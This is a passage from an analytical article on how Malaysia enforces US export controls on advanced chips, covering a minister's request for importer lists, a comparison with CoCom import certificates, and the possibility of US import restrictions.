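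On 1 December Johari told parliament that his officials could not enforce the American controls because they did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked the United States for a list of the importers. With it, Malaysia could track the chips in a register and check that nobody had sent them on to China.

The request showed that the 2025 export permit had not given Malaysia the names of the chips' buyers. Johari was right that the Americans, or at least Nvidia, knew more about the buyers than he did. Malaysia could also have collected the names itself by requiring an import permit, although that would have slowed deliveries to an industry it was trying to attract. The American authorities will have most of this information for future sales, because non-American buyers need licences and exporters must report sales to American buyers. Chips that entered during the three years without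 licences will be harder to trace, and any that smugglers took to China will mostly date from then.

CoCom's import certificates would have dealt with this, because the Malaysian government would have learned each buyer's name before the chips left the factory. The government would also have had to accept some responsibility for the buyers it approved, which it can avoid under the present arrangement.

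Speaking separately in parliament the same day, Anwar said that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit. But he would not agree to conditions that prevented China or any other country from investing in Malaysia or producing chips there.

The rule of 19 November does not require Malaysia to bar Chinese investors. A Chinese company can still build a data centre there, but it needs an American licence to fill it with American chips or to rent many such chips from someone else. Anwar could therefore defend Malaysia's openness to China while his officials helped to enforce rules that made much of the planned Chinese investment less attractive. This arrangement would be harder to maintain if Chinese companies began to make advanced chips in Malaysia, because Washington would then want controls on Malaysian products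 and could not impose them by licensing American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that, besides downgrading countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, it might seek restrictions on imports from them. This could be the most serious threat for Malaysia, because it would affect the semiconductors the country sells to the United States as well as the chips it buys.
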